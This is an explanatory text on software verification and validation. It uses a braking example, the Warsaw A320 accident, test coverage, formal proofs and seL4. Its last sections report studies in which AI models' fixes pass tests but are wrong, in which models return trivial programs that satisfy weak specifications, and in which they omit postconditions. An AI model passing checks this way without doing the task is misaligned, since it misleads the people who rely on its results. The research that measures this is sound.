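Boehm supported this advice with figures, but they are better evidence for verification than for validation. In a study at IBM, formal inspections saved 23% of programmers' time during coding and reduced errors in operation by 38%. Another study, of projects without inspections, estimated that design inspections would have caught 58% of the errors. On one project, an automated tool compared the descriptions of 186 program modules and found more than 50 significant inconsistencies, using less than $30 of computer time. These methods are good at finding places where a design contradicts itself or its requirements. The figures provide little evidence about how often a review exposes a requirement that is clear and consistent but wrong.

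Boehm nevertheless listed all of them under "continuous validation". Using a tool to find mismatched module descriptions is verification by his own two questions. Boehm used the terms loosely himself, so it is not surprising that other people did too.

His evidence on validation came mostly from individual projects. In the 1979 paper he described an order-processing system whose programmers had done "a beautiful job" of structured programming. They started from the top, as the method required, but spent too little effort deciding what the top should be. The new system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual one it replaced. Another well-structured system couldn't keep up with its users' workload, which an early study of that workload would have shown.

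The same paper explains why two obvious remedies don't work well. The first is to settle all the requirements at the start and then freeze them, but at one IBM software organisation, the requirements of an average project changed by 25% during development. The second is to deliver a first version and adjust it when users complain, but by then the users may have built their own procedures around its faults, and those procedures are very hard to change. Some medical information systems were so far from what doctors would accept that their owners scrapped them.

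Boehm concluded from this that engineers who accept an arbitrary specification and write a correct program for it "are not discharging our full responsibility as software engineers". In his view, they also have to help develop an appropriate specification and make sure the result is useful to people. This is a much heavier responsibility than the 1983 IEEE definition of validation places on them.

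### Whether anyone needs to separate the two

The National Research Council committee observed in 1993 that some practitioners no longer sorted their work into verification and validation. They had some good reasons, since many activities serve both purposes. If engineers drive the car towards a dummy obstacle on a wet track, the software's log may show that it sent the brake command at the required 29 metres, while the car still hits the dummy. The run is a pass for verification and a failure for validation, so arguing about which of the two the engineers were doing would waste their time.

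The IEEE standards don't require every task to be classified as either verification or validation. Most tasks in both the 1986 and 2004 editions are simply V&V tasks, and in 2004 IEEE described the two processes as "interrelated and complementary", each using the other's results.

Merging verification and validation can hide errors in the requirements. Comparing software with a written requirement is easier to plan, count and automate than finding out whether the requirement is right, so a team with one budget for "V&V" may spend nearly all of it on the comparison. Suppose the braking team reports that its software passed all 400 of its V&V tests. This sounds thorough, even if every test assumed that the 8 m/s² requirement was right. If the team had to report separately on how it knew that the requirement suited the intended use, it would have to cite evidence about rain or leave an obvious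 gap in the report.

The practitioners were probably right that classifying every activity is not worth the effort. It is more useful to classify the conclusions. The engineers on the wet track can record from one test both that the software met its requirement and that the requirement was wrong for the road. If they record only that the test failed, a programmer might look for a bug that does not exist.

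## Why software can meet its requirements and still fail its purpose

The engineers on the wet track recorded that the software had met its requirement and that the car had hit the dummy. Both can be true because the requirement covers only signals and a number. Testing the software alone doesn't check how these relate to what the car does on the road.

Michael Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out what this connection is in a series of papers starting in 1992. Zave recalls that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues such as control and the refinement of requirements. They concluded that the environment is "the only thing" about requirements, rather than just the most important one. *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000), a short article they wrote with two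 co-authors, condenses the result.

### From the program to the world

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which is the computer with its program, from the environment in which people install it. A lift's environment includes the shaft, the motor, the buttons and the passengers. The requirement, R, describes an effect the customer wants in the environment, such as the lift coming to the floor where somebody pressed the button. As at the traffic lights, the specification, S, covers only the signals that pass between the two. The assumptions about the surroundings form a further set of statements, W, about facts that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter is E, for environment.) The engineers have to show that the machine satisfies S, and also that

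W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts the statements on the left can deduce the one on the right, with no further knowledge of the environment.

In Jackson's lift, a sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor is switched off. These facts belong to W. The machine starts the motor, waits for the sensor to come on and then switches the motor off. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it stops 0.25 inches short, which is close enough for people to step out.

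Suppose wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, so that it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips. The program still satisfies S, because it switched the motor off at the right signal. A programmer could study the code without finding the fault, because the code contains nothing about how far a lift coasts.

Software alone cannot meet some requirements. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift has no signal that identifies who pressed a button or who left, so no specification could achieve this without different equipment.

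Verification covers whether the machine satisfies S. Validation covers whether W is true and whether R captures what people need, which the formula leaves out. The deduction is harder to classify. A reviewer can check it at a desk, much as in the design reviews that most of the classic definitions call verification. But its purpose is to show that the specification serves the customer. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of slides for students at the University of Waterloo, calls the scheme the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

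The braking software goes wrong only in W. R is that the car stops before the obstacle, S is that the software sends the brake command at the calculated distance, and W includes the deceleration of 8 m/s². R does follow from W and S, and the arithmetic is right. On a wet road W is false, so the deduction shows nothing about what the car will do. (Logicians would call such an argument valid but unsound, which is unhelpful vocabulary here.)

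Checking W, the assumptions about the physical world, is much harder than checking a program. Computers are built so that a statement about them is, for practical purposes, either true or false. Statements about the physical world are less clear-cut, and Jackson warns that any general one may have an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, people may argue about whether one car hit another in traffic, but not about whether somebody pressed a key on a keyboard. Engineers therefore need help from people who know the road or the lift shaft. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, also describes requirements validation as highly dependent on such knowledge.

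W must also describe the environment as it will be once the system is running. Jackson notes that a new system may unpredictably change things such as traffic patterns and human habits. If drivers come to rely on automatic braking and watch the road less, an assumption about their attention that was true when the engineers wrote it down may be false a few years later.

*The Engineering Roles of Requirements and Specification* criticizes the scheme for separating requirements from specifications without explaining how to use the separation to assure that a system is valid. This criticism seems right. Writing out W makes it obvious that the engineers have assumed something about grip, but someone still has to realize that rain could make the assumption false.

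### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died, one of the pilots and a passenger. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 has two devices that help it stop. Spoilers are panels that reduce the wings' lift, so that more of the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Using either at the wrong moment in flight would be dangerous, so the aircraft's computers blocked both until certain signals indicated that it had landed.

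A computer cannot directly detect that an aircraft is on the runway, so the designers used the load on the two main landing gear legs as a proxy and, for the spoilers, wheel speed as well. The table sets this out in Jackson's scheme. The investigators didn't use the scheme, so R and W are reconstructed from the logic they described.

| Part of the scheme | For the A320 | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
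| R | Once the aircraft is on the runway, the crew can use the spoilers and reversers. In the air, they cannot | The devices stayed locked for 9 seconds after the right wheels touched |
| S, spoilers | Extend when selected, if each main leg carries at least 6,300 kg or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots | As specified |
| S, reversers | Deploy when selected, if each main leg carries at least 6,300 kg | As specified |
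| W, load | An aircraft on the runway puts that much weight on each leg | False at first |
| W, wheels | The wheels of an aircraft rolling on the runway turn at about its speed | False, because the tyres slid on water |
| W, sensors | The sensors report load and wheel speed correctly | Apparently true |

The right wheels touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots (315 km/h). The pilot tried the wheel brakes, which did not respond, and asked his colleague to help. The brakes had a separate condition that the wheels first reach 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer. In other passages, the investigators gave this threshold as 72 knots. The left landing gear leg registered its load at 15:33:57, after the aircraft had covered another 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. The spoilers were fully out 2 seconds later,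 the reversers reached full power after another 3, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (133 km/h).

Too little weight on the wheels helped to defeat both of the spoilers' conditions, although they look like a main signal and a backup. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the landing with a numerical model. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic figures from experience, but his result for the distance at which the aircraft slowed to 70 knots was within 2 metres of the real one. He calculated that at the airspeed at which the nose wheel touched, the wings were still supporting 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. Only 9.3 tonnes rested on the wheels, and the two main legs needed 12.6 between them. The crew had also banked to the right against a crosswind, so one leg took most of the load. With so little weight on them, the worn tyres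 slid on the standing water without spinning up.

*Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020), a set of teaching slides, presents a simpler version of the accident. It gives the specification as "reverse thrust enabled iff wheel pulses are detected" ("iff" means "if and only if"), which makes the false assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves along the runway. According to the Main Commission, however, wheel speed had no part in unlocking the reversers. The slides make the right general point, but they identify the wrong signal for an engineer to fix in the A320.

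The pilots' manual was not much clearer. Ladkin (1995), in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, quotes its rule that the spoilers extend "At MLG touch down", where MLG stands for main landing gear. The manual applies the 72-knot condition to the take-off run. Leyman describes the condition differently again, as needing only one main wheel on the ground. Neither version would have helped much if the right tyres never spun up. The crew thought they had touched down when the right wheels hit the runway, and the bounce misled them into thinking both legs were on the ground, but the computers did not register a touchdown until 9 seconds later.

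Jackson warns against relying on everyday words of this kind, such as "flight", because people can disagree about whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. They can also disagree about whether an aircraft is "on the runway" when its right and nose wheels are rolling but its left wheels are in the air. If it is, the fault is in W. Otherwise, the braking system satisfied R for at least part of the 9 seconds, and R was a poor description of what the pilots needed.

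### Whose intended use?

The Main Commission blamed incorrect decisions by the crew and did not name the software as the cause. It added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected the crew's actions. The crew could still have climbed away for another attempt, but they landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind of about 18 knots when the limit was 10. The tower's wind information was out of date, but the cockpit instruments showed the tailwind.

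One could therefore argue that the braking logic was valid for its intended use, and that this landing fell outside that use. Leyman's calculations partly support this. He found that if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's speed and tailwind limits and landed with the wings level, both main landing gear legs would have taken the load in time and the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres.

The margin was thin, however. Leyman estimated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots if they expected sudden changes of wind, which left 3 knots to spare in winds that might reach 30. Airbus's manual allowed only 15, which left a reasonable margin of 8. Testing the software against its specification could not have revealed how little margin Lufthansa's procedures left.

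After the accident, the investigators recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override, because the crew had no way to release the spoilers or reversers themselves. Leyman examined another remedy, a trigger that needs only one main leg and the nose leg, as on the larger A330 and A340. At Warsaw the nose wheel touched 6 seconds before the left leg registered its load, so braking could have begun about 500 metres earlier. His table gives a stopping point of 2,745 metres with this change alone, just inside the runway. (His text gives a more comfortable 2,510 metres, but in the table that figure also assumes that the tyres didn't slide.)

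With the new trigger, S would depend on a weaker assumption about the world. Weakening an assumption is often easier than making it true. Nobody can keep every runway dry, for example, or every landing level. But a looser trigger might also deploy the spoilers during a bounce, so the engineers would have to validate it too.

### Five activities instead of two

Jackson contrasts failures of this kind with ordinary programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. A machine with such an error does not satisfy its specification, S, and a tester can in principle find the fault without knowing anything about patients or hospitals.

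Real failures don't always divide neatly into failures of verification and failures of validation. In *Requirements Development, Verification, and Validation Exhibited in Famous Failures*, Bahill and Henderson (2005) distinguish five activities: developing requirements, verifying requirements, validating requirements, verifying a system and validating a system. They give examples of famous systems whose makers did these activities well or badly.

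*A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (Kannan and Salado, 2025) formally defines the last four. In this account, verifying requirements means checking only that each one makes a single statement, follows the rules of the language and doesn't contradict itself. Validating requirements means checking that a system meeting them would satisfy the written needs. "Brake at 29 metres" is therefore a verified requirement, but it isn't valid for wet roads. The table applies the five activities to several failures.

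| Failure | Activity that could have caught it | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The Therac-25's programming errors | Verifying the system | The program did not do what its specification required |
| A demand for "real-time response" | Verifying the requirements | The phrase has no definite meaning to test |
| Boehm's well-programmed but unhelpful order-processing system | Developing the requirements | The team spent too little effort deciding what the system should do |
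| The car that assumes 8 m/s² | Validating the requirements, or validating the system on a wet road | Either would do, but the first is cheaper |
| Mariner 1 | Verifying the system or validating the requirements | Accounts disagree about whether the code or the equations lacked the bar |
| The A320 at Warsaw | Validating the requirements, or validating the system | The crew also broke the limits on its use |

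The Warsaw accident fits the table badly because the five activities cover only the engineers' work, and the official cause was the crew's decisions. Leyman used a US Air Force definition in which a cause is anything that, if corrected, would have prevented the accident or reduced the harm. The crew's decisions, the design and the weather all qualify. He concluded that trying to single out one of them was not useful.

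Faults between two components can be hard to classify. Suppose a supplier's sensor sends the car's speed in kilometres per hour, but the braking software treats the number as metres per second. At 20 m/s the software receives 72, calculates a stopping distance of 338 metres and brakes far too early. If the sensor's specification required metres per second, the sensor fails verification. If it required kilometres per hour, both components may satisfy their own specifications, and the mistake is in what the software engineers assumed about the sensor. The car behaves the same way in both cases, so investigators would need the specifications to classify the fault.

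### Verification and validation as ways of gaining knowledge

Kannan and Salado treat both activities as ways in which people learn about a system. They start from three axioms, which they think need no further justification:

1. Somebody can collect information about a system.
2. Somebody can collect information about how the system operates with other systems.
3. A person's confidence in something depends on the information that person has.

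The first axiom describes verification and the second validation. The rest of the theory uses a logic in which knowledge must be true but beliefs may be false. After a test, the engineers know its result, for example that the software sent the brake command at 29 metres. They only come to believe that the software meets its requirement, because they could always make more observations.

A requirement is sufficient for a need if believing that the system meets the requirement entails believing that it satisfies the need. It is necessary if the second belief entails the first. A valid requirement is both sufficient and necessary. Several of the theorems cover requirements that are only one of these, and the braking system at 20 m/s illustrates the results.

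A car intended only for dry roads might be required to start braking at least 54 metres before an obstacle. Meeting this requirement is sufficient for stopping in time but not necessary, because 29 metres would be enough. Engineers who verify that the car meets the requirement can also believe that it will stop in time. But seeing the car stop safely doesn't show that it met the requirement, since it may have started braking at 40 metres.

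A car designed for wet and dry roads might be required to brake at least 29 metres before an obstacle. Meeting this requirement is necessary for stopping in time on every road, but not sufficient. Engineers can verify thoroughly that the car meets it and still have no grounds for believing that the car will stop in time in the rain. However, if they establish that the car stops in time on every road, they can conclude that it brakes at least 29 metres before the obstacle.

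Kannan and Salado conclude from such results that verification can also serve as validation if the engineers believe they have derived the requirements correctly from the needs. This result is useful, but it also describes how the braking engineers went wrong. They believed that 8 m/s² was right, so every test the software passed made them more confident that the car was safe. Jackson's scheme requires W to be true, whereas Kannan and Salado's theory requires only that the engineers believe their derivation is correct. The theory can therefore explain why a team might reasonably stop after verification, but it can't be used to determine whether the team should have stopped.

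Kannan and Salado use "needs" for what people have written down and "goals" for what they actually want. They call a system that satisfies the written needs "proxy-valid". Another theorem is that such a system cannot be valid if the written needs are invalid with respect to the goals. The idea is sound, but "cannot" is too strong, because their definition also makes a set of needs invalid if it includes something superfluous. If a customer adds that the car must be red, a red car that stops in time still achieves the goal. Even a system built to inadequate needs might achieve the goal by luck, like the car whose programmer left out the 2. The safer conclusion is that meeting inadequate needs does not guarantee meeting the goals.

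Demanding that requirements be necessary also causes a practical difficulty, because engineers like safety margins. If a car needs 54 metres to stop and they require it to start braking 60 metres away, a car that starts at 57 is safe but fails the requirement, so the requirement isn't strictly necessary. Kannan and Salado judge necessity relative to a chosen way of building the system, which may allow for some margins, but sufficiency surely matters most for safety.

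The theory's main additions to Jackson's scheme are this difference between the two directions and a reason to ask how strongly a team believes in its requirements, and why. Kannan and Salado support the theory with proofs and short examples but no evidence from real projects, so it is too early to say whether engineers who use it make fewer mistakes.

### Validation one level down

Kannan and Salado treat validation differently when a system is part of a larger one. The part's purpose is to help the larger system meet its requirements, so validating the part means verifying that the larger system meets them.

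In the braking system, the function that computes the stopping distance passes verification if it returns the right number. It passes validation if the software containing it sends the brake command at the specified moment, which also verifies the software. The software passes validation if the car stops on the test track as required, which also verifies the car. There is no larger specification for the car to meet, so its makers have to find out whether it prevents crashes on real roads.

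This rule makes sense for a parts supplier, because the supplier then knows whose requirements to check against. But every check at the lower levels can miss a mistake in a high-level requirement. If the car's requirement covers only a dry track, the function and the software are both valid by this definition, and every supplier can truthfully report that its product has passed.

Kannan and Salado also suggest that successfully integrating a system implies that its subsystems are valid. This holds only if the system's success depended on the subsystem in question. The successful Ranger flights, for example, did not validate the faulty part of Mariner 1's guidance program, because they never relied on it.

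On the A320, the maker of a load sensor could have shown that it reported the load correctly, and the programmers could have shown that the spoilers responded to the sensor as specified. But only someone who could picture the whole aircraft on a flooded runway, with one wing low, could judge whether a load of 6,300 kg on each landing gear leg was a good sign that it had landed.

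## How software is checked against its requirements

To verify the braking software, engineers accept the figure of 8 m/s² and check only whether the program brakes at the required distance. They use several methods because each misses errors that another can catch.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | The written requirement | Questions and corrections | Something nobody thought to write down |
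| Traceability | The requirement, design, code and tests | Links between them, and a list of gaps | A link to code that does the wrong thing |
| Static analysis | The code, without running it | Warnings | A wrong formula in tidy code |
| Requirement-based testing | The requirement and the running program | Passes and failures | A failure on inputs nobody tried |
| Coverage measurement | The code and a record of the tests | A list of code the tests didn't exercise | A requirement nobody implemented |
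| Proof | The code and a formal specification | A proof, or a step that fails | A mistake in the specification or the assumptions |

### From the wording to the code

Suppose a draft requirement reads "The car shall brake fully as soon as an obstacle is within its stopping distance." A reviewer might ask what delay "as soon as" allows, whether "within" includes an obstacle at exactly that distance, and what should happen if the speed sensor fails. The engineers could then rewrite the requirement as "When the measured gap to an obstacle is at most the stopping distance, the software shall send the full-brake command within 10 milliseconds." Sensor failure would need a separate requirement.

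In *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982) recommended drafting test cases and their expected results at the requirements stage, because this helps show whether the requirements are testable. They called omissions "particularly pernicious and difficult to discover". A missing requirement is harder to notice than a vague one because there is no text for a reviewer to question.

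Engineers then record which parts of the design and code implement each requirement, and which tests check it. If a requirement has no link to any code, the programmers have probably forgotten it. Code with no link to a requirement may do something nobody asked for. For example, a leftover debugging routine might disable the brakes when somebody plugs in a laptop.

Some code lacks a requirement for more innocent reasons. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to testing aircraft software, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain that programmers almost always have to add details that nobody could work out from the original requirements. Engineers should write these down as "derived requirements", because otherwise they will probably go untested.

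In the braking software, suppose the programmers decide to store speeds in millimetres per second and distances in millimetres, as 32-bit whole numbers. The function that decides whether to brake is then three lines long:

```
delay_part = v / 5
braking_part = v * v / 16000
return gap <= delay_part + braking_part
```

Here v is the speed in mm/s and gap is the distance to the obstacle in mm. Dividing v by 5 gives the distance travelled during the 0.2-second delay, and 16,000 is twice the deceleration of 8,000 mm/s². At 20 m/s, v is 20,000 and the two terms are 4,000 and 25,000, which add up to the usual 29 metres.

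A static analysis tool examines this code without running it. Among other things, it checks how data move through the program, so it could warn that a programmer had used `braking_part` before giving it a value. It would not flag the mistake of leaving the 2 out of the formula, which gives 8,000 instead of 16,000, because dividing by 8,000 is ordinary arithmetic.

### What tests can and can't show

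A test at 20 m/s would reveal the missing 2. Under the requirement, the software should brake at a gap of 29,000 millimetres but not at 29,001, and the faulty program would brake at both. Testers also try abnormal inputs, such as a negative speed. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against working out the expected results from the code, because people tend to assume that whatever the program does is correct.

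The three lines contain another mistake, which the tests at 20 m/s would not reveal. The largest number that fits in a signed 32-bit variable is 2,147,483,647, and `v * v` exceeds it at speeds above 46,340 mm/s, or 167 km/h. The result then typically wraps round to a negative number. At 170 km/h, the function calculates a stopping distance of about −120 metres instead of the correct 149. The gap cannot be negative, so the car does not brake. Tests at speeds up to 160 km/h would all pass.

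Testers cannot practically try every input to a real braking system, because it follows an obstacle over many successive readings. For a single reading, speeds of up to 70 m/s and gaps of up to 200 metres give about 14 billion combinations, which would take roughly four hours to test at a million tests a second. Testing every combination of two readings at the same rate would take about six million years. Testers therefore have to choose a sample, and can only infer that the program also works on the inputs they left out.

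That inference can be poor even with carefully chosen tests. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real problems from software projects to the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Its fixes passed all the hidden tests for 85.0% of them. Other AI models then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the correct one, and the share of problems counted as solved fell to 58.2%. The paper describes the drop as about a quarter, which is a share of all 500 problems; nearly a third of the fixes that had passed the tests were wrong.

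### Four tests for A and (B or C)

Coverage is a measure of how much of a program its tests exercised. For example, a car with a radar and a camera might be programmed to brake if automatic braking is on and either sensor reports an obstacle within the stopping distance. Before sending the brake command, the program evaluates A and (B or C), where A means that automatic braking is on, B that the radar reports such an obstacle, and C that the camera does. A, B and C are called conditions, and the whole expression is called a decision.

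Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome on its own. American aviation guidance demanded it for the most critical software. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | A: on | B: radar | C: camera | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

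Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests, compared with 1,048,576.

Hayhurst and colleagues compare MC/DC with several other measures. The next table shows them applied to the same decision, where TTF means that A and B are true and C is false.

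| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests that satisfy it | A mistake these tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | TTF | The car always brakes |
| Decision coverage | Make the decision both true and false | TTF, FTF | The program ignores both sensors |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition both true and false | TFF, FTT | The car never brakes |
| Condition/decision coverage | Do both of the above | TTT, FFF | A programmer wrote "or" instead of "and" |
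| MC/DC | Show each condition changing the outcome on its own | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT | A programmer left out the brackets |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | All eight | None in how the conditions combine |

Leaving out the brackets is a realistic mistake. In many programming languages, "A and B or C" means "(A and B) or C". All four MC/DC tests still give the expected results, and each condition changes the outcome on its own, so the tests achieve full coverage of the faulty code. But if the driver has turned automatic braking off and the camera reports an obstacle, the car brakes anyway. A fifth test, with the system off and both sensors reporting an obstacle, would expose the fault. A tester would probably think of it after reading a requirement that the car must not brake automatically when the system is off.

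Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. Engineers should write tests from the requirements and then see which code the tests missed. If some code never ran, they should look for a missing requirement or test, or for code that shouldn't be there. Writing an extra test from the code would raise coverage without checking that the code meets any requirement.

Full coverage also can't show that something is missing from the code. If the programmers forgot that drivers can turn the system off, the code contains no A, and tests of B and C alone would cover it completely. Two tests, with gaps of 29,000 and 29,001 millimetres at 20 m/s, are enough to fully cover the three-line function by every measure in the table, although it fails at 170 km/h.

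### Proving three lines of code

A proof can cover all the inputs at once. It needs a formal specification, which for a single function usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must then be true when it finishes. For the braking function, they could be:

- **Precondition:** v is between 0 and 46,340, and gap is between 0 and 200,000.
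- **Postcondition:** the function returns true if gap is at most d − 2, and false if gap is greater than d, where d is the exact value of v/5 + v²/16,000.

The postcondition allows a tolerance of 2 millimetres because whole-number division drops any fraction. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Since v is at most 46,340, `v * v` is at most 2,147,395,600, which fits in 32 bits.
2. Each division loses less than 1, so the sum of the two parts is more than d − 2 and no more than d.
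3. If gap is at most d − 2, it is smaller than this sum, so the function returns true. If gap is greater than d, it is larger than the sum, so the function returns false.

This argument covers every speed and gap that the precondition allows, without anyone running the program. Engineers usually write such proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step.

If the engineers had left the speed limit out of the precondition, they could not have completed step 1, and the failed step would have led them to the fault at 170 km/h. A static analysis tool that tracks the range of each variable might also find it. The engineers could then fix the code by storing the product in a 64-bit variable. If they instead keep the limit in the precondition, the proof succeeds but does not apply to a car travelling at 170 km/h, which still won't brake. Somebody therefore has to check that the rest of the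 system always satisfies the precondition.

The proof also depends on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, and on the processor that carries them out. The proof takes the gap as an input, so it can't show that the sensors measured the gap correctly. It also doesn't show that the answer arrives within the required 10 milliseconds.

### What the seL4 proof leaves out

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves exactly as specified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still take on trust. This includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code in the version for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system up, and the hardware itself. They also assume that devices able to write directly to memory won't overwrite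 the kernel.

The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct. That assumption is no longer needed on some processors, where an automatic tool checks the machine code against the C code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also describes a separate proof of how long the kernel's operations can take, for machine code running on an ARM11 processor.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of proved code. In that time, people found errors in versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover, such as one for several processor cores. They also found small errors in each unproved area of the proved versions: the start-up code, the assumptions about the hardware and the assumptions about the compiler. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because start-up code and code that coordinates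 several cores may be harder to get right, but the record would still be hard to explain without the proof.

Similar evidence exists for CompCert, a C compiler that also has a correctness proof. The seL4 project quotes researchers who used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong-code errors.

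seL4's developers still test the proved code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they meant the kernel to do, which the proof can't show.

Engineers can also check some requirements and assumptions while a system runs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning, checked them with a program verifier and built monitors to watch the running system. The monitors detected faults the engineers had introduced on purpose. In the experiments, some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

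### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few projects could afford proofs like seL4's, because specialists had to write them by hand. AI models can now write many of them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. They gave nine models thousands of specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

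Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the models had to construct more of it themselves. The researchers also thought that the Verus tasks were harder than the Dafny ones partly because of overflow, the problem with `v * v`. Dafny's ordinary whole numbers have no maximum size, so the braking function would need no speed limit there. The overflow could return if somebody rewrote the proved program by hand in a language with 32-bit numbers.

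Those results are from September 2025 and already well out of date. In July 2026, Kan reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 318 lemmas, or intermediate results, in a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

Results have also improved sharply on NTP4VC, a set of 600 statements that arise in proving industrial programs correct. The study that introduced it found that the best specialised AI provers could prove only 3%, even with eight attempts each. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) used an Anthropic model with no extra training to prove 588 of the statements and show that nine others were false.

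To find harder problems, researchers translated Rust programs into Lean, keeping details such as the fixed size of numbers, and had an AI agent write statements about the programs. Given 30 minutes per statement, their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It left nearly all the others unresolved, and some of these may be false.

Larger programs are also harder to prove correct, because changing one part can break proofs elsewhere. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write software with several interdependent modules and prove it correct. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent tested.

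People can also guide the models. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026) describes a ten-step procedure that combines Claude Code, a programming agent, with testing and human review. The procedure produced checked proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, some of them challenging.

### Proved but wrong

When proofs took a lot of human work, the person writing one usually had to study the specification for months and had many chances to notice mistakes in it. An AI model can now produce the proof before anyone has read the specification carefully. It may also find an easy program that satisfies the specification but isn't useful. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful results and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification was too weak, the models sometimes gave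 trivial solutions that satisfied it.

Suppose, for example, that the braking function's postcondition is "if the function returns true, then gap is at most d". This prevents needless braking, but a function that always returns false also satisfies it, and a car with that function never brakes. The engineers also need to specify the converse, that the function returns true whenever gap is at most d.

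*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore passes.

They also recreated an existing system for generating proved programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs the system wrote for a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked basic matters, such as whether they would finish, but not whether they gave the right answers. The model was following an example in its instructions that also had no postcondition, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to write one. The result does show that a high acceptance rate can be poor evidence that programs are correct.

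The researchers' own system requires each program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully proved programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 failed on another. Mistakes in the specifications are a likely cause, though faulty tests or errors in translating the programs could also explain some failures.

Missing postconditions also occur outside that experiment. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications that language models and older tools had produced and a verifier had accepted. About a quarter had no postcondition or came with code that the model had changed. Many of the others also allowed wrong answers.

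A model can also copy a program's mistakes into the specification it writes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs. When a model's specification let a faulty program pass, the model had more often copied the program's mistakes than written a specification that was merely too weak to catch them. The Minuteman engineers had the same problem when they wrote requirements from a finished program.

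In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 97.4% of the specifications that an AI system wrote matched the intent of the problem description. An AI judge had passed seven incorrect ones, and random testing caught two of those. But Ma and colleagues found that only 56% of the specifications Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for their 500 software problems passed an audit by other AI models. Most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. Much of the difference is probably because Ma and colleagues' problems involved large existing programs and often had vague descriptions, but the two studies also used different methods.

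In the same study, Claude solved 85% of the problems without a specification and about 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it solved no more than it did without one. Part of the gain from a correct specification came from learning which functions to change, but the specification added about 7 percentage points over that information alone.

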